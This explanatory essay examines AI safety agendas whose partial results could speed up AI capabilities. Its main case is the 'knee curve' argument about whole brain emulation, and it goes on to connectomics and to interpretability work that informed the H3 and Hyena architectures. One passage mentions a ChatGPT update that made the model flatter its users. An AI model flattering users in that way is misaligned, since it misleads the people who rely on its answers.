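# Safety research whose intermediate products are riskier than its goals

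## How can research toward a safe goal be most dangerous halfway?

AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Some of its research programmes would make the world safer if they succeeded, but the work along the way produces models, methods and knowledge that could help other people build more powerful and more dangerous AI.

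An agenda is a research programme with a particular goal, and its endpoint is the finished result that would meet that goal. An intermediate product is anything the agenda creates before then, such as a model, a method, a dataset or a piece of knowledge. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever its aims, and alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. A spillover occurs when safety research unintentionally helps people build more capable systems. The literature often calls this a capabilities externality.

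Whole brain emulation is the clearest example. Its goal is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. The emulation could think very fast and would have human values, so some people see it as a safer route to machine intelligence than building it from scratch. But long before anyone can copy a person, neuroscientists may discover enough about how the brain learns to make ordinary AI much stronger.

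Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. If it reaches its goal, developers could tell before releasing a system whether it was deceptive or otherwise unsafe. But understanding why a model works also helps engineers build a stronger one.

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do the work of alignment. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, divides that work into running experiments, improving the theory of what alignment should aim at, and directly making particular systems more aligned. An AI that did all three well would be a very capable researcher, and its developers would have to rely on it before it had found the methods for aligning it.

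### The knee curve

Much research pays off roughly in proportion to how much of it is done. The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that brain emulation research does not. It grants that a true emulation of a human would do humanity a great deal of good, but claims that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, and that a programme which makes real progress will most likely end up in that range. On a graph of the work's value against the share of problems solved, the line starts near zero, falls, stays low, and rises sharply near the end. The essay calls this a "knee curve".

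The reasoning is that a project whose partial results are not powerful has not come very far. If the results are powerful, people who build AI will take them, because their job is to find uses for pieces of intelligence and they already have the staff and equipment. It is also much easier to get some of the brain's abilities into a computer than all of them.

The 5% and 95% figures illustrate only that the harmless beginning and the beneficial end are both small parts of the research. They are not measurements, because nobody has a full list of the problems or a way to weigh them against each other. The essay's author also disclaims any expertise in neuroscience and describes the opinions as recent. So the numbers matter little, and the argument depends on the claim that the research becomes dangerously useful well before it provides safety.

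*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Daniel Eth, 2017) compares three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as smart as humans in most or all respects. Programmers could write it from scratch, borrow some features of the brain's architecture to make "neuromorphic" AI, or emulate a particular brain. Eth plotted expected safety against similarity to the human brain by combining two curves. One slopes downward, because a more brain-like system is messier and harder to align with any chosen set of values. The other rises for systems especially close to a human brain, because only those start out with compassion and the rest of human values. The combined curve is J-shaped, with neuromorphic AI near the bottom.

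Eth's horizontal axis shows kinds of finished machine, whereas the knee curve shows stages of progress, but the mechanism is much the same. In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post summarising a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Katja Grace wrote that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to be economically useful. The same reasoning applies beyond brain emulation. Whenever an agenda's results become useful to AI builders at one level of progress but protective only at a higher one, the programme has to cross the gap between the two.

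Brain emulation research could produce partial results for decades before anyone emulates a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that models of some very small brains could arrive within the decade, and that a project on a brain of under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) similarly describes simulating a small animal's brain function as possible in the next several years, and human emulation as perhaps possible within our lifetime.

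The risk shown by the knee curve applies to programmes that succeed as well as those that fail. A programme that stalls at 60% leaves behind partial results and no emulation. But a successful programme also passes through 60%, and whatever leaks at that point cannot be taken back. Finishing helps only if the programme reaches its endpoint before other people turn the leaked parts into something dangerous, or if the finished result can somehow undo the damage. The shape of the curve is not enough to settle how the chance of finishing should weigh against the depth of the dip, which requires an expected-value calculation.

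### How intermediate products escape

Intermediate products come as artefacts, ideas and tools, and they get away from their makers by different routes.

An artefact, such as a capable AI model or a working simulation of a piece of brain, already does something. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the whole ability without having to understand it. Artefacts can therefore escape through theft, sale or deliberate release. They can also do harm without escaping, if their makers use them carelessly or if a capable AI system acts in ways its makers did not intend. In the discussion under the knee-curve essay, its author describes a theft case in which a careful team is still working from a mouse brain towards a human one when someone else takes the mouse emulation, multiplies the cortex, and trains the result to be as capable as possible.

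An idea, such as a learning algorithm, may be short enough to explain over lunch. Researchers spread such ideas when they publish or change jobs. The essay also mentions "stimulus diffusion", where outsiders learn only that a thing can be done and then work out for themselves how to do it. In the textbook case, Europeans knew from Chinese imports that porcelain existed, and early in the eighteenth century a workshop in Saxony found its own way of making it. A laboratory that guards its files closely can still reveal that something is possible by announcing a success.

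Research tools spread openly because other scientists have good reasons to want them. The makers of a better brain scanner, for example, sell it or publish the design. A tool that can handle a whole system can generally also handle part of one. The essay uses this point against a project that would copy the brain without understanding it, arguing that a team able to copy an entire human brain could have copied a small piece of cortex some time earlier, and so could anyone else with the same equipment.

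Research tools differ in which field they help most. Eth argued that emulation needs more knowledge of the brain's details, while neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding. Eth therefore favoured work on nanoscale neural probes, devices that could record activity inside a living brain at a scale finer than a single cell. Eth considered emulation unlikely without them, so building them should favour emulation over neuromorphic AI. But Eth's paper also lists the probes among the technologies that would advance neuroscience and, through it, neuromorphic AI. Whether the recommendation is sound depends on how much each side gains, which Eth doesn't quantify.

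One kind of product leads to another. A scanner produces data, somebody finds an algorithm in the data, and somebody else builds a model around the algorithm. Restricting access to the model achieves little if the scanner is already on sale.

### Dual use and disputed endpoints

Scientists and regulators call research that can serve both good and bad ends "dual use". The hazard usually lies in the finished product. A uranium enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb only once it works, so stopping early is the cautious choice. On a knee curve, where the hazard comes before the protection, stopping in the middle leaves the world with most of the hazard and none of the protection. A cautious person would therefore want either not to start or to be very sure of finishing.

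Other critics question the endpoint itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, calls the safety case for emulation weak. It argues that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and that they may not teach us much about human values that we couldn't learn more cheaply from people and language models. It finds most of their value in a narrow scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation technology time to mature. A commenter under the knee-curve essay objected that emulated people who had greatly enhanced their own minds would hold enormous power over everyone else, and that human societies have a poor record of treating their weaker members well. If so, the right-hand end of the curve should be lower.

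One can accept either criticism without the other. Someone may think a finished emulation would be wonderful but too dangerous to develop, or that developing it would be harmless but the result wouldn't be worth the money. The criticisms do compound, though, because the less a finished emulation is worth, the less harm along the way it can justify. If it is worth nothing, there is no knee, and the programme only does harm.

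### From differential development to coupled technologies

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for the idea that the order of inventions matters for safety. Bostrom argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, probably nobody can stop it for good. The world has too many independent powers and too little surveillance, and for something like a self-replicating nanobot, even one breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. Vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should come before many independent powers can attack with it. Nielsen (2024) credits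 the paper with the term but says the concept is older.

The advice is easy to follow when the protective and dangerous technologies are separate projects, but much harder when developing the protective one requires developing the dangerous one first. The 2002 paper touches on such a link. Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He allowed a possible exception if reaching superintelligence by "uploading" human minds proved important, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

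Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the link technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled when developing the first has a strong tendency to bring about the second, either because the second is a necessary step towards the first or because it is an obvious next application. The book's main example is brain emulation and neuromorphic AI. *Superintelligence 27* summarises the worry that people who try to build brain emulation may get neuromorphic AI, which is probably bad. The diagram *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* shows neuromorphic AI as a possible result of incomplete or improper whole brain emulation.

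Suppose emulation is the safest of the three routes to AGI, neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous, and AI written from scratch is in between. Eth explains that, because of coupling, it may still be better to promote AI written from scratch, since a push for emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead. Eth accepts this as a general rule but argues for exceptions, including the neural probes.

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) restates the principle as guidance for research funders and regulators. It recommends using the relative timing of technologies across a whole portfolio to reduce risk. This can mean delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that make a risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it. These categories work well for separate technologies, but an agenda with a knee curve fits two of them at different times, because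 it increases risk for years and becomes a safety technology only at the end.

### When the problem goes away

The dip occurs only if somebody else can use the partial results. The knee-curve essay gives a hypothetical exception, in which the first 95% of the work on a brain scanner produces no brain data and then all the data arrive at once. The essay calls this very unlikely, which is reasonable because scanning methods tend to give noisy and expensive results for years before they give good ones.

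More realistically, partial results may exist but be of no use to AI builders, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in the discussion under the essay. Byrnes agreed that a project to create true human emulations would probably do net harm, but objected to arguing about research in such general terms instead of asking what a given piece of work enables. Byrnes's own field is AI that learns by pursuing rewards. Researchers there can study how a system learns to pursue a reward, which anyone building AGI must solve, or what the reward should be, which AI builders hardly need and mostly ignore. Progress on choosing the reward could therefore help alignment with almost no spillover.

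The essay's author replied that such work does sound safe because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, and that it will probably fail partly for the same reason. Their deepest disagreement is over whether the knowledge that makes AI safe is the same knowledge that makes it powerful. If it is, no agenda worth pursuing can avoid a more dangerous middle stage, but if the two are even partly separate, some can. Neither of them offers a general proof, and it is hard to see what one would look like, so the question has to be examined one agenda at a time.

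A single well-funded project could also avoid this problem by keeping everything secret until the end, so that its partial results helped nobody else. The essay finds this implausible for a project so large, so long and so dependent on many kinds of specialist. It also notes that secrecy hinders alignment research, because a small group cut off from everyone else is less likely to solve a very hard problem.

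Finally, some benefits may arrive before the endpoint. A method that finds a dangerous flaw in a current model is useful even if researchers never fully understand such models. Byrnes makes a similar case for maps of the connections between neurons, which might show how drives such as compassion arise in the brain and so help alignment researchers without any emulation. If enough of the value arrives early, the curve dips only a little or not at all, and the choice is an ordinary trade of some spillover for some safety. Byrnes argues in the same exchange that the benefit required to justify spillover "should be high but not infinite". The essay expresses doubt that researchers or their funders can tell a good trade from a bad one, given how often they have already got it wrong.

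## Does the path to whole brain emulation pass through dangerous AI?

Emulating a brain requires first learning a great deal about brains, so the danger depends on which of those findings would help somebody build AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the alignment researcher who wrote the knee-curve essay, thinks any project that got close to a true human emulation would already have produced something dangerous. Several people who replied to the essay think AI builders either already have the relevant discoveries or would have little use for them.

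### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

To emulate a brain, researchers have to scan it to find out which neurons connect to which, and learn the rules by which each neuron responds to its inputs and changes with experience. The scan produces a map of the connections, called a connectome, but the map doesn't show how a given neuron will respond to a signal or change over time.

Scientists make detailed connectomes with electron microscopes. They image the brain in thin layers, software follows each fibre from one layer to the next, and people correct the software's mistakes. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) explains that blur between layers is a serious problem because whoever traces a fibre has to tell it apart from the fibres just above and below it, as well as those beside it.

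The method now works for insects. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain) describes a complete map of an adult male fly's brain and central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. A mouse has about 70 million. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) cites a 2023 estimate for mapping them by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading of the traced fibres would cost another $7–21 billion. Proofreading is therefore at least 95% of the total cost, so the price of a mouse connectome depends mainly on how fast the tracing software improves.

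More researchers are also gaining access to the microscopes. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. Bock now wants to bring the same fast imaging to the rest of biology.

The second task is further behind. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since the 1980s, and critics still complain that there is no convincing digital worm. Part of the trouble is how much a connectome leaves out. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, mentions the brain's non-neuronal cells, information that neurons may store by switching genes on and off, and chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, the junctions where neurons meet. ("X-risk" is short for existential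 risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.)

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twenty years of work on both tasks and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Its online overview, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), identifies experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain neuron by neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical and ethical limits will probably always rule out such recordings in humans.

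Researchers therefore try to infer what they can't record. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse in one area of mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, so a scan alone can reveal at least one electrical property. In two well-known fruit fly models from 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues and Cowley and colleagues instead set parameters by training the models to perform a task or reproduce behaviour. The MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with over 500 million synapses, and recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons there.

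### Would a finished emulation be safe?

The usual argument that whole brain emulation is safe is that people know what they are getting. Wong (2024) bases this argument on a one-to-one mapping of an existing person's brain in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, written for Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation. Byrnes argues more fully that a copy of a kind person should be kind and a copy of a reasonably clever person reasonably clever, whereas an AI built another way might have alien motives and unknown abilities. Many such copies, running fast, could spend what felt to them like centuries on the alignment problem. Governments might also permit emulations and ban every other kind of AGI.

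An emulation that could do only what its original could do would be a weak defence against superhuman AI. To end that danger, it would probably have to improve its own mind, and then nobody would know what it would become. Benson-Tilsen considers a true emulation well worth the risk, but accepts that it might accidentally damage its values while modifying itself, or that power might corrupt it. Testimony from the original's friends and colleagues would not help much, because they know only how that person behaves with one body, one lifetime and other people to answer to, and an emulation would have none of those limits.

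The copy might also be wrong from the start. Benson-Tilsen expects errors to leave whole processes missing or distorted, which would do more harm than a little random noise. The emulated person might stop forming new concepts, or no longer dread things that people ought to dread. Byrnes worries about one such case, in which scientists understand the parts of the brain that learn before they understand the parts that supply its drives. They could then make an emulation as clever as the original but without the instincts that made the original safe. Byrnes suggests that such "weird, mad" emulations might still be worth running for a minute or so to ask what felt wrong.

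Tests would quickly reveal an emulation's lack of intelligence, but a lack of compassion might not show until the emulation had real power over somebody. The safety argument therefore depends on an extremely accurate copy, and that requirement lengthens the dangerous middle of the knee curve.

### Why the parts would come first

Benson-Tilsen uses "partial brain emulation" to mean anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even if it can't speak, think or learn. A very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron would count, and by extension so would the tools and knowledge for making one.

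Some features of the brain are much easier to study than others. Small brains are easier to study than large ones, and the surface is easier to reach than the interior. A type of circuit repeated thousands of times is easier to work out than one that occurs once. Researchers can directly watch electrical signals that last milliseconds, but changes in gene activity over hours are harder to follow. Every scanning method is limited in coverage, detail or speed, or is expensive. A project would therefore capture the easier features first and might wait many years for the rest. Extra funding would speed this up, but researchers would still capture the features at different times.

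Under such a broad definition, partial emulations will almost certainly come before whole ones. It is less clear whether they would be dangerous. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that there is a sharp threshold in the quality of the technology. An emulation hardly runs below that threshold but runs well slightly above it. On that view, a half-finished emulation is nearly worthless as a worker. It could still be valuable as a component, which worries Benson-Tilsen. An AI developer could use a better learning algorithm from an emulation even if the simulated brain couldn't hold a conversation.

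Machine learning makes the problem worse, according to Benson-Tilsen. Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, then using models of that relationship to fill in the missing behaviour of neurons in larger brains. Benson-Tilsen objects that training can make an emulation work better without making it more human. Many different components could usefully replace a human neuron, but few would work the way the neuron does. Usefulness is also easier to measure than resemblance to a person. A team that trained its incomplete emulation until it performed well would have a stronger AI that was less human than the parts it started from, and would have shown others how to build one.

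The seriousness of this concern depends on what the model is trained to do. A model trained to fit thousands of facts about real synapses, such as the result on synapse size, should stay close to biology. Training a fly model on a task is closer to what Benson-Tilsen fears. In the discussion under the essay, Benson-Tilsen reads the 2025 proposal as mostly about inferring electrical properties from structure, which is the more reassuring kind of training. But synapse size reveals little about how neurons change over hours and days, and a team that wanted to finish without that information would be tempted to train the model on tasks instead.

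In the final step of the argument, AI developers use the results. Benson-Tilsen has the impression that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and explains this by saying neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough to offer much worth taking. That may be right, but it also discounts the most obvious evidence against the argument. Stalled projects don't test the argument well either. The Blue Brain Project began simulating a rodent brain in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals with about €1 billion. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data but fell short of several of its original aims. It is a fair example of a project that stopped partway, but Benson-Tilsen would probably say it stopped too early to be dangerous.

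### Copying without understanding

A team could try to avoid discovering anything dangerous by copying a brain without understanding it. If it had a scanner that located every atom in a brain and a computer that could simulate them all, it would never need to extract a learning algorithm or model a piece of cortex. If the simulation failed, the team could shut down and publish nothing.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that the idea is coherent but asserts, without much argument, that no real project could stick to it. Every serious proposal for making emulation affordable simplifies something, and a team can't safely simplify a neuron until it knows which details matter. The team would also want small test emulations along the way. The knee-curve essay points out that equipment that can copy a whole brain can also copy part of one.

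Byrnes also thinks copying without understanding is impractical because it would take too much computing. Byrnes writes that even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the 1972 video game *Pong* transistor by transistor in real time. Someone who understands the game can rewrite it for almost any machine. According to Byrnes's 2023 essay, researchers who want to understand a part of the brain in this sense need observations, an idea of what that part is for, an idea of an algorithm that could achieve it, and enough hours of work to fit these together. Emulation based on understanding requires the algorithm, which is also what an AI developer would want most. Byrnes thinks that even a complete human connectome, stored before anyone understood it, would bring emulation only close to a tie with other brain-like AI.

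### The 30-second human

Neurons send electrical signals in thousandths of a second, but learning also depends on slower chemistry, which changes cells' shapes, connections and gene activity over minutes, hours and days. Some people hope to emulate only the fast electrical signals, without discovering the learning rules.

Benson-Tilsen replies that such an emulation might match the original person for a second or thirty seconds, but not for ten minutes. It would form no lasting memories or new concepts. Benson-Tilsen guesses that an emulation that matched a person for one minute would be about as useful as today's language models. Byrnes takes a similar view, regarding language models as already a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people know. Byrnes would instead worry about a system that reproduced the way people work out something new.

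Some thinking doesn't require the brain to rewire itself. For example, someone asked to imagine an upside-down purple tree can immediately answer questions about it, even if they have never thought about one before. Solving a hard research problem does require rewiring, because after a few hours the researcher is using ideas they didn't have at the start.

One commenter suggested using large numbers of copies to make up for each one behaving like a person for only a limited time. The copies could form a hierarchy, in which every copy divides its task and passes the pieces to fresh copies. The commenter gave at least a 20% chance that copies lasting six months could save the world this way within five years. Benson-Tilsen didn't find that crazy, but thought a six-month copy would be nearly as hard to make as a permanent one. Copies lasting only thirty seconds couldn't tell good work from bad,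 so they would have to let serious mistakes through or reject almost everything.

Benson-Tilsen was very sceptical of two-minute copies and still sceptical of thirty-minute ones. Five or ten hours began to seem plausible, though the system might need a hundred or even ten thousand times as much computing as simply having people do the work. Benson-Tilsen thought a month would probably be enough. These are guesses about an organisation nobody has built, and the commenter was more hopeful about two-week copies than Benson-Tilsen was about short-lived ones in general. But the lifetimes each of them considered useful are long enough for people to learn on the job, so leaving out the learning rules would remove most of the benefit along with the danger.

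### Starting with animals

Another commenter thought that any decent project would start with fruit flies, go on to mice, and then perhaps emulate a small primate before attempting a human mind, and would find out early which biological details mattered. Progress would be easy to see, because scientists of ordinary ability could run a battery of tests on an emulated mouse and compare it with real mice, whereas nobody can check an attempt at AI alignment so directly. The commenter also doubted that an emulated mouse would ever become dangerous, however long it ran.

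Animal trials would expose many copying faults before anyone ran a human emulation, but they would not prevent spillover, because each successful animal emulation is itself an intermediate product. Benson-Tilsen fears a stolen and enlarged mouse cortex more than a whole emulated mouse, and a primate's cortex would be an even better starting point. The commenter answered that an AI grown from a chimpanzee emulation would probably be better aligned than a scaled-up language model. That might be true if the developer kept the whole chimpanzee, but someone who wanted only the cortex would have no reason to keep the rest.

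The commenter's stronger point was that even a perfect brain scan might not be enough to understand how intelligence works. Engineers can already inspect every activation inside a language model, but this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. This weakens the claim that scanning will reveal the brain's algorithms, but a developer could still train a working simulation without understanding it, as developers already do with language models.

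The same commenter doubted that leaks mattered, since AI companies are already improving their systems without help from neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen replied that emulation can rescue humanity only if a human mind has some important ability that those systems lack. A successful project would therefore have to put that ability into a computer for the first time, and others could then take it. This reply is strong against anyone who wants emulations because they could outthink AI. It is weaker if emulations are valuable mainly because people can trust them, since a rival developer wouldn't steal trustworthiness to make a system more powerful.

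### Mapping the drives instead of the cortex

Byrnes is also wary of attempts at true human emulation but strongly supports connectomics, the mapping of neural connections. In the 2023 essay, Byrnes divides the brain into two kinds of machinery. The cortex, the cerebellum and some other regions run large-scale learning algorithms, which Byrnes regards as more or less the secret of human intelligence. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the innate drives, which make pain feel bad and eating feel good when a person is hungry. Byrnes believes these drives also include the social instincts that give rise to friendship and morality.

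Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives first and the learning algorithms much later. Otherwise developers may have brain-like AI and not know how to give it compassion, even if they want to. Neuroscience is going the other way, because almost all researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions. They study how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, and Byrnes wants more of them to work on how the brain calculates the reward.

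A connectome of the cortex would mostly record what a brain has learned, like a list of a trained AI model's parameters, and would show only indirectly how the brain learns. The cortex is also fairly uniform, so a small laboratory can study one of its repeating circuits in detail without waiting for a map of the whole brain. Thousands of papers already describe such circuits. Byrnes thinks that if cortical wiring could reveal how the cortex learns, most of the data needed is already public.

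The hypothalamus and brainstem have no such repeating pattern. Byrnes describes a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own particular function, such as tracking loneliness. Specialists carefully describe about ten more each year, and at that rate describing them all would take centuries. A connectome would show researchers which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain what each one does.

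IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* makes a similar case for funding. Existing maps of brain fragments omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Meanwhile, AI developers shape their models' behaviour with methods such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from people, which seem not to change the models' internal drives. A discussion participant who helped create the IFP essay said a White House document on funding priorities had cited it. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that neuroscience done for emulation could lead to fast brain-computer connections long before anyone emulates a person, and that these might also help with alignment.

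Benson-Tilsen is only slightly persuaded. Emulating a person requires mapping the cortex along with everything else, and human cortex may differ enough from mouse cortex to give AI developers new ideas. Publishing a mouse connectome would also make it easier to build the mouse emulation that Benson-Tilsen fears. But Benson-Tilsen admits not knowing whether a project limited to connectomics would help AI capabilities, and says the essay's argument wasn't mainly about such projects.

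Timing is a bigger problem for Byrnes's case. In 2023 Byrnes thought it was not crazy to hope for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. Someone at the Princeton laboratory that led the first adult fly connectome replied that even a mouse connectome would take roughly a decade, and called that estimate somewhat optimistic. By 2026 Byrnes was talking about a basic human connectome in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money or technology fell short, followed by years of analysis. Byrnes also gives somewhat less than even odds that AGI is more than twenty years away. So a human connectome would probably come too late to influence the first AGI unless AI progresses more slowly than Byrnes expects. An animal connectome could come sooner, but Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's.

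That lowers the expected benefit without making the project look dangerous. The work would still be useful if governments delayed AGI, and its spillover is small if Byrnes is right about the cortex. Byrnes accepts some risk of speeding up AI even from a dream project. Benson-Tilsen, who distrusts such tradeoffs, suggested that they both write down numbers to find where they differ.

### Flourish and the demand for partial results

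At least one well-funded company already wants what Benson-Tilsen fears emulation research would supply. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* reported that Thomas Reardon, who led Meta's work on a wristband for controlling devices, was raising money for a startup called Flourish to develop energy-efficient AI. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company had raised $500 million by June. This is more than a faithful emulation of an insect's brain might cost. About a fifth of the money reportedly came from Bezos.

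Reardon, a neuroscientist, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. They plan an in-house laboratory with electron microscopes, which will reportedly be used to study cortical columns, among other subjects. Many scientists believe these structures of neurons are important to how the brain processes information. The company says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that consumption more than tenfold. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. It plans to put a model that can learn continuously on consumer devices before then.

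Deutscher mentions no plan for superhuman AI, but a tenfold saving in electricity could let a developer run about ten times as much AI on the same power supply. A model that learned continuously the way a brain does would also depend on the kind of algorithm that Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes both want to keep undiscovered for as long as possible. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as wanting to collect data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

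Some AI companies would almost certainly use brain research if it gave them anything useful. It may not, since investors have put large sums into plenty of ideas that didn't work. The existence of Flourish also slightly weakens the case against emulation research, because a small emulation project adds less to the danger if companies are already looking for the brain's algorithms directly. Benson-Tilsen names another group, Astera Neuro, with a similar plan and similar funding, but still thinks that an unusually talented emulation team could get further than anyone expected and then lose control of its results. According to the essay, the advice might change if Flourish or another group had found the brain's algorithms but not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have few secrets left to leak, and it might be worth racing to finish one.

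## Has interpretability research made AI more capable?

Researchers have studied the insides of neural networks for more than a decade, and some designers of new models have credited their work. Interpretability therefore has a record to examine, whereas the case against brain emulation rests mostly on forecasts, because neuroscience has so far given AI developers little they could use.

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. Some interpretability researchers trace circuits, which are groups of components that carry out one recognisable step. Others train probes, which are small classifiers that use the activations to estimate whether a concept is present, for example whether the model is stating a falsehood. Researchers can also alter the activations and watch how the behaviour changes to test whether the network uses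 what the probe found.

Interpretability findings could make a model more capable in several ways. A designer who knows which circuit does a job can look for an architecture that does it with less compute. An engineer can trace a fault to its cause inside the model instead of guessing from its answers. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, gives the example of the ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's testers noticed before release that the model felt "off", and better debugging tools might have helped them find out why. Developers could also choose better training data. In June 2026 Goodfire published a method called Predictive Data Debugging, which is meant to reveal what a model will learn from a dataset before anyone trains on it. Most directly, developers can reward or penalise a model during training based on its activations.

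### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

The best-documented case involves model architecture. Most large language models are Transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their central operation, attention, compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described circuits in Transformers called induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next. Olsson's group argued that these circuits account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

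State space models are an alternative to attention that needs less computation. The amount grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. The models process the text in order and keep a running summary, called the state, which they update at each token by a fixed rule: new state = A × old state + B × new token. Training sets the matrices A and B. In 2022, these models still predicted language noticeably worse than Transformers did. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tasks connected with induction heads to find out why.

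In the induction task, a model reads 30 tokens. A special marker appears once in the sequence and again at the end, and the model must name the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". Fu and colleagues ran these tasks on two-layer models. They also trained 12-layer language models of each design on web text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

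| Design | Induction task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space models could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It combines one state space model that holds the last few tokens with another that can hold information for the rest of the text, and it uses multiplication as a gate between them. If a text pairs "a" with "3", the first model still holds "a" when "3" arrives, so the gate opens and the second model stores "3". When "a" appears again, a second gate opens and the layer outputs "3".

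A model built only from H3 layers came within 0.4 perplexity points of the Transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer with a lower perplexity, 19.6. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public text dataset, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable Transformer.

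### Hyena and its successors

Several of the same researchers worked on the next design, Hyena. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) added tests of counting, arithmetic and finding the most common token, and made the recall task much longer. They identified three features of attention that seemed to matter: its calculation changes with the input, its number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the text, and any token can influence any later one. Hyena reproduces these features without attention by alternating gates with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over everything read so far. A small neural network supplies the weights.

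On sequences of 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model answered 97.2% of recall questions correctly, compared with 0.6% for H3. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters matched a Transformer of the same size. Poli and colleagues report that Hyena took 20% less computation to train, although the totals they list (3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations against 4.77 × 10¹⁹) give a saving of about 18%.

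That saving comes entirely from avoiding attention's comparisons between tokens. Those comparisons are a smaller share of the work in wider models and a larger share on longer texts, so a much bigger model trained on texts of the same length would save less. Hyena ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but attention was faster on texts shorter than about 4,000.

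Models of this line are still being developed, mostly in combination with attention. In December 2023, Tri Dao, who co-led the H3 paper, and Albert Gu introduced Mamba, a state space model whose update rule changes with the input. They too tested their design on an induction-heads task. Nvidia's 2025 Nemotron-H models combine many Mamba layers with a few attention layers, much as the H3 hybrid did with H3 layers. The Arc Institute built Evo 2, a large DNA model, on a descendant of Hyena. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose little about the architecture of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything similar.

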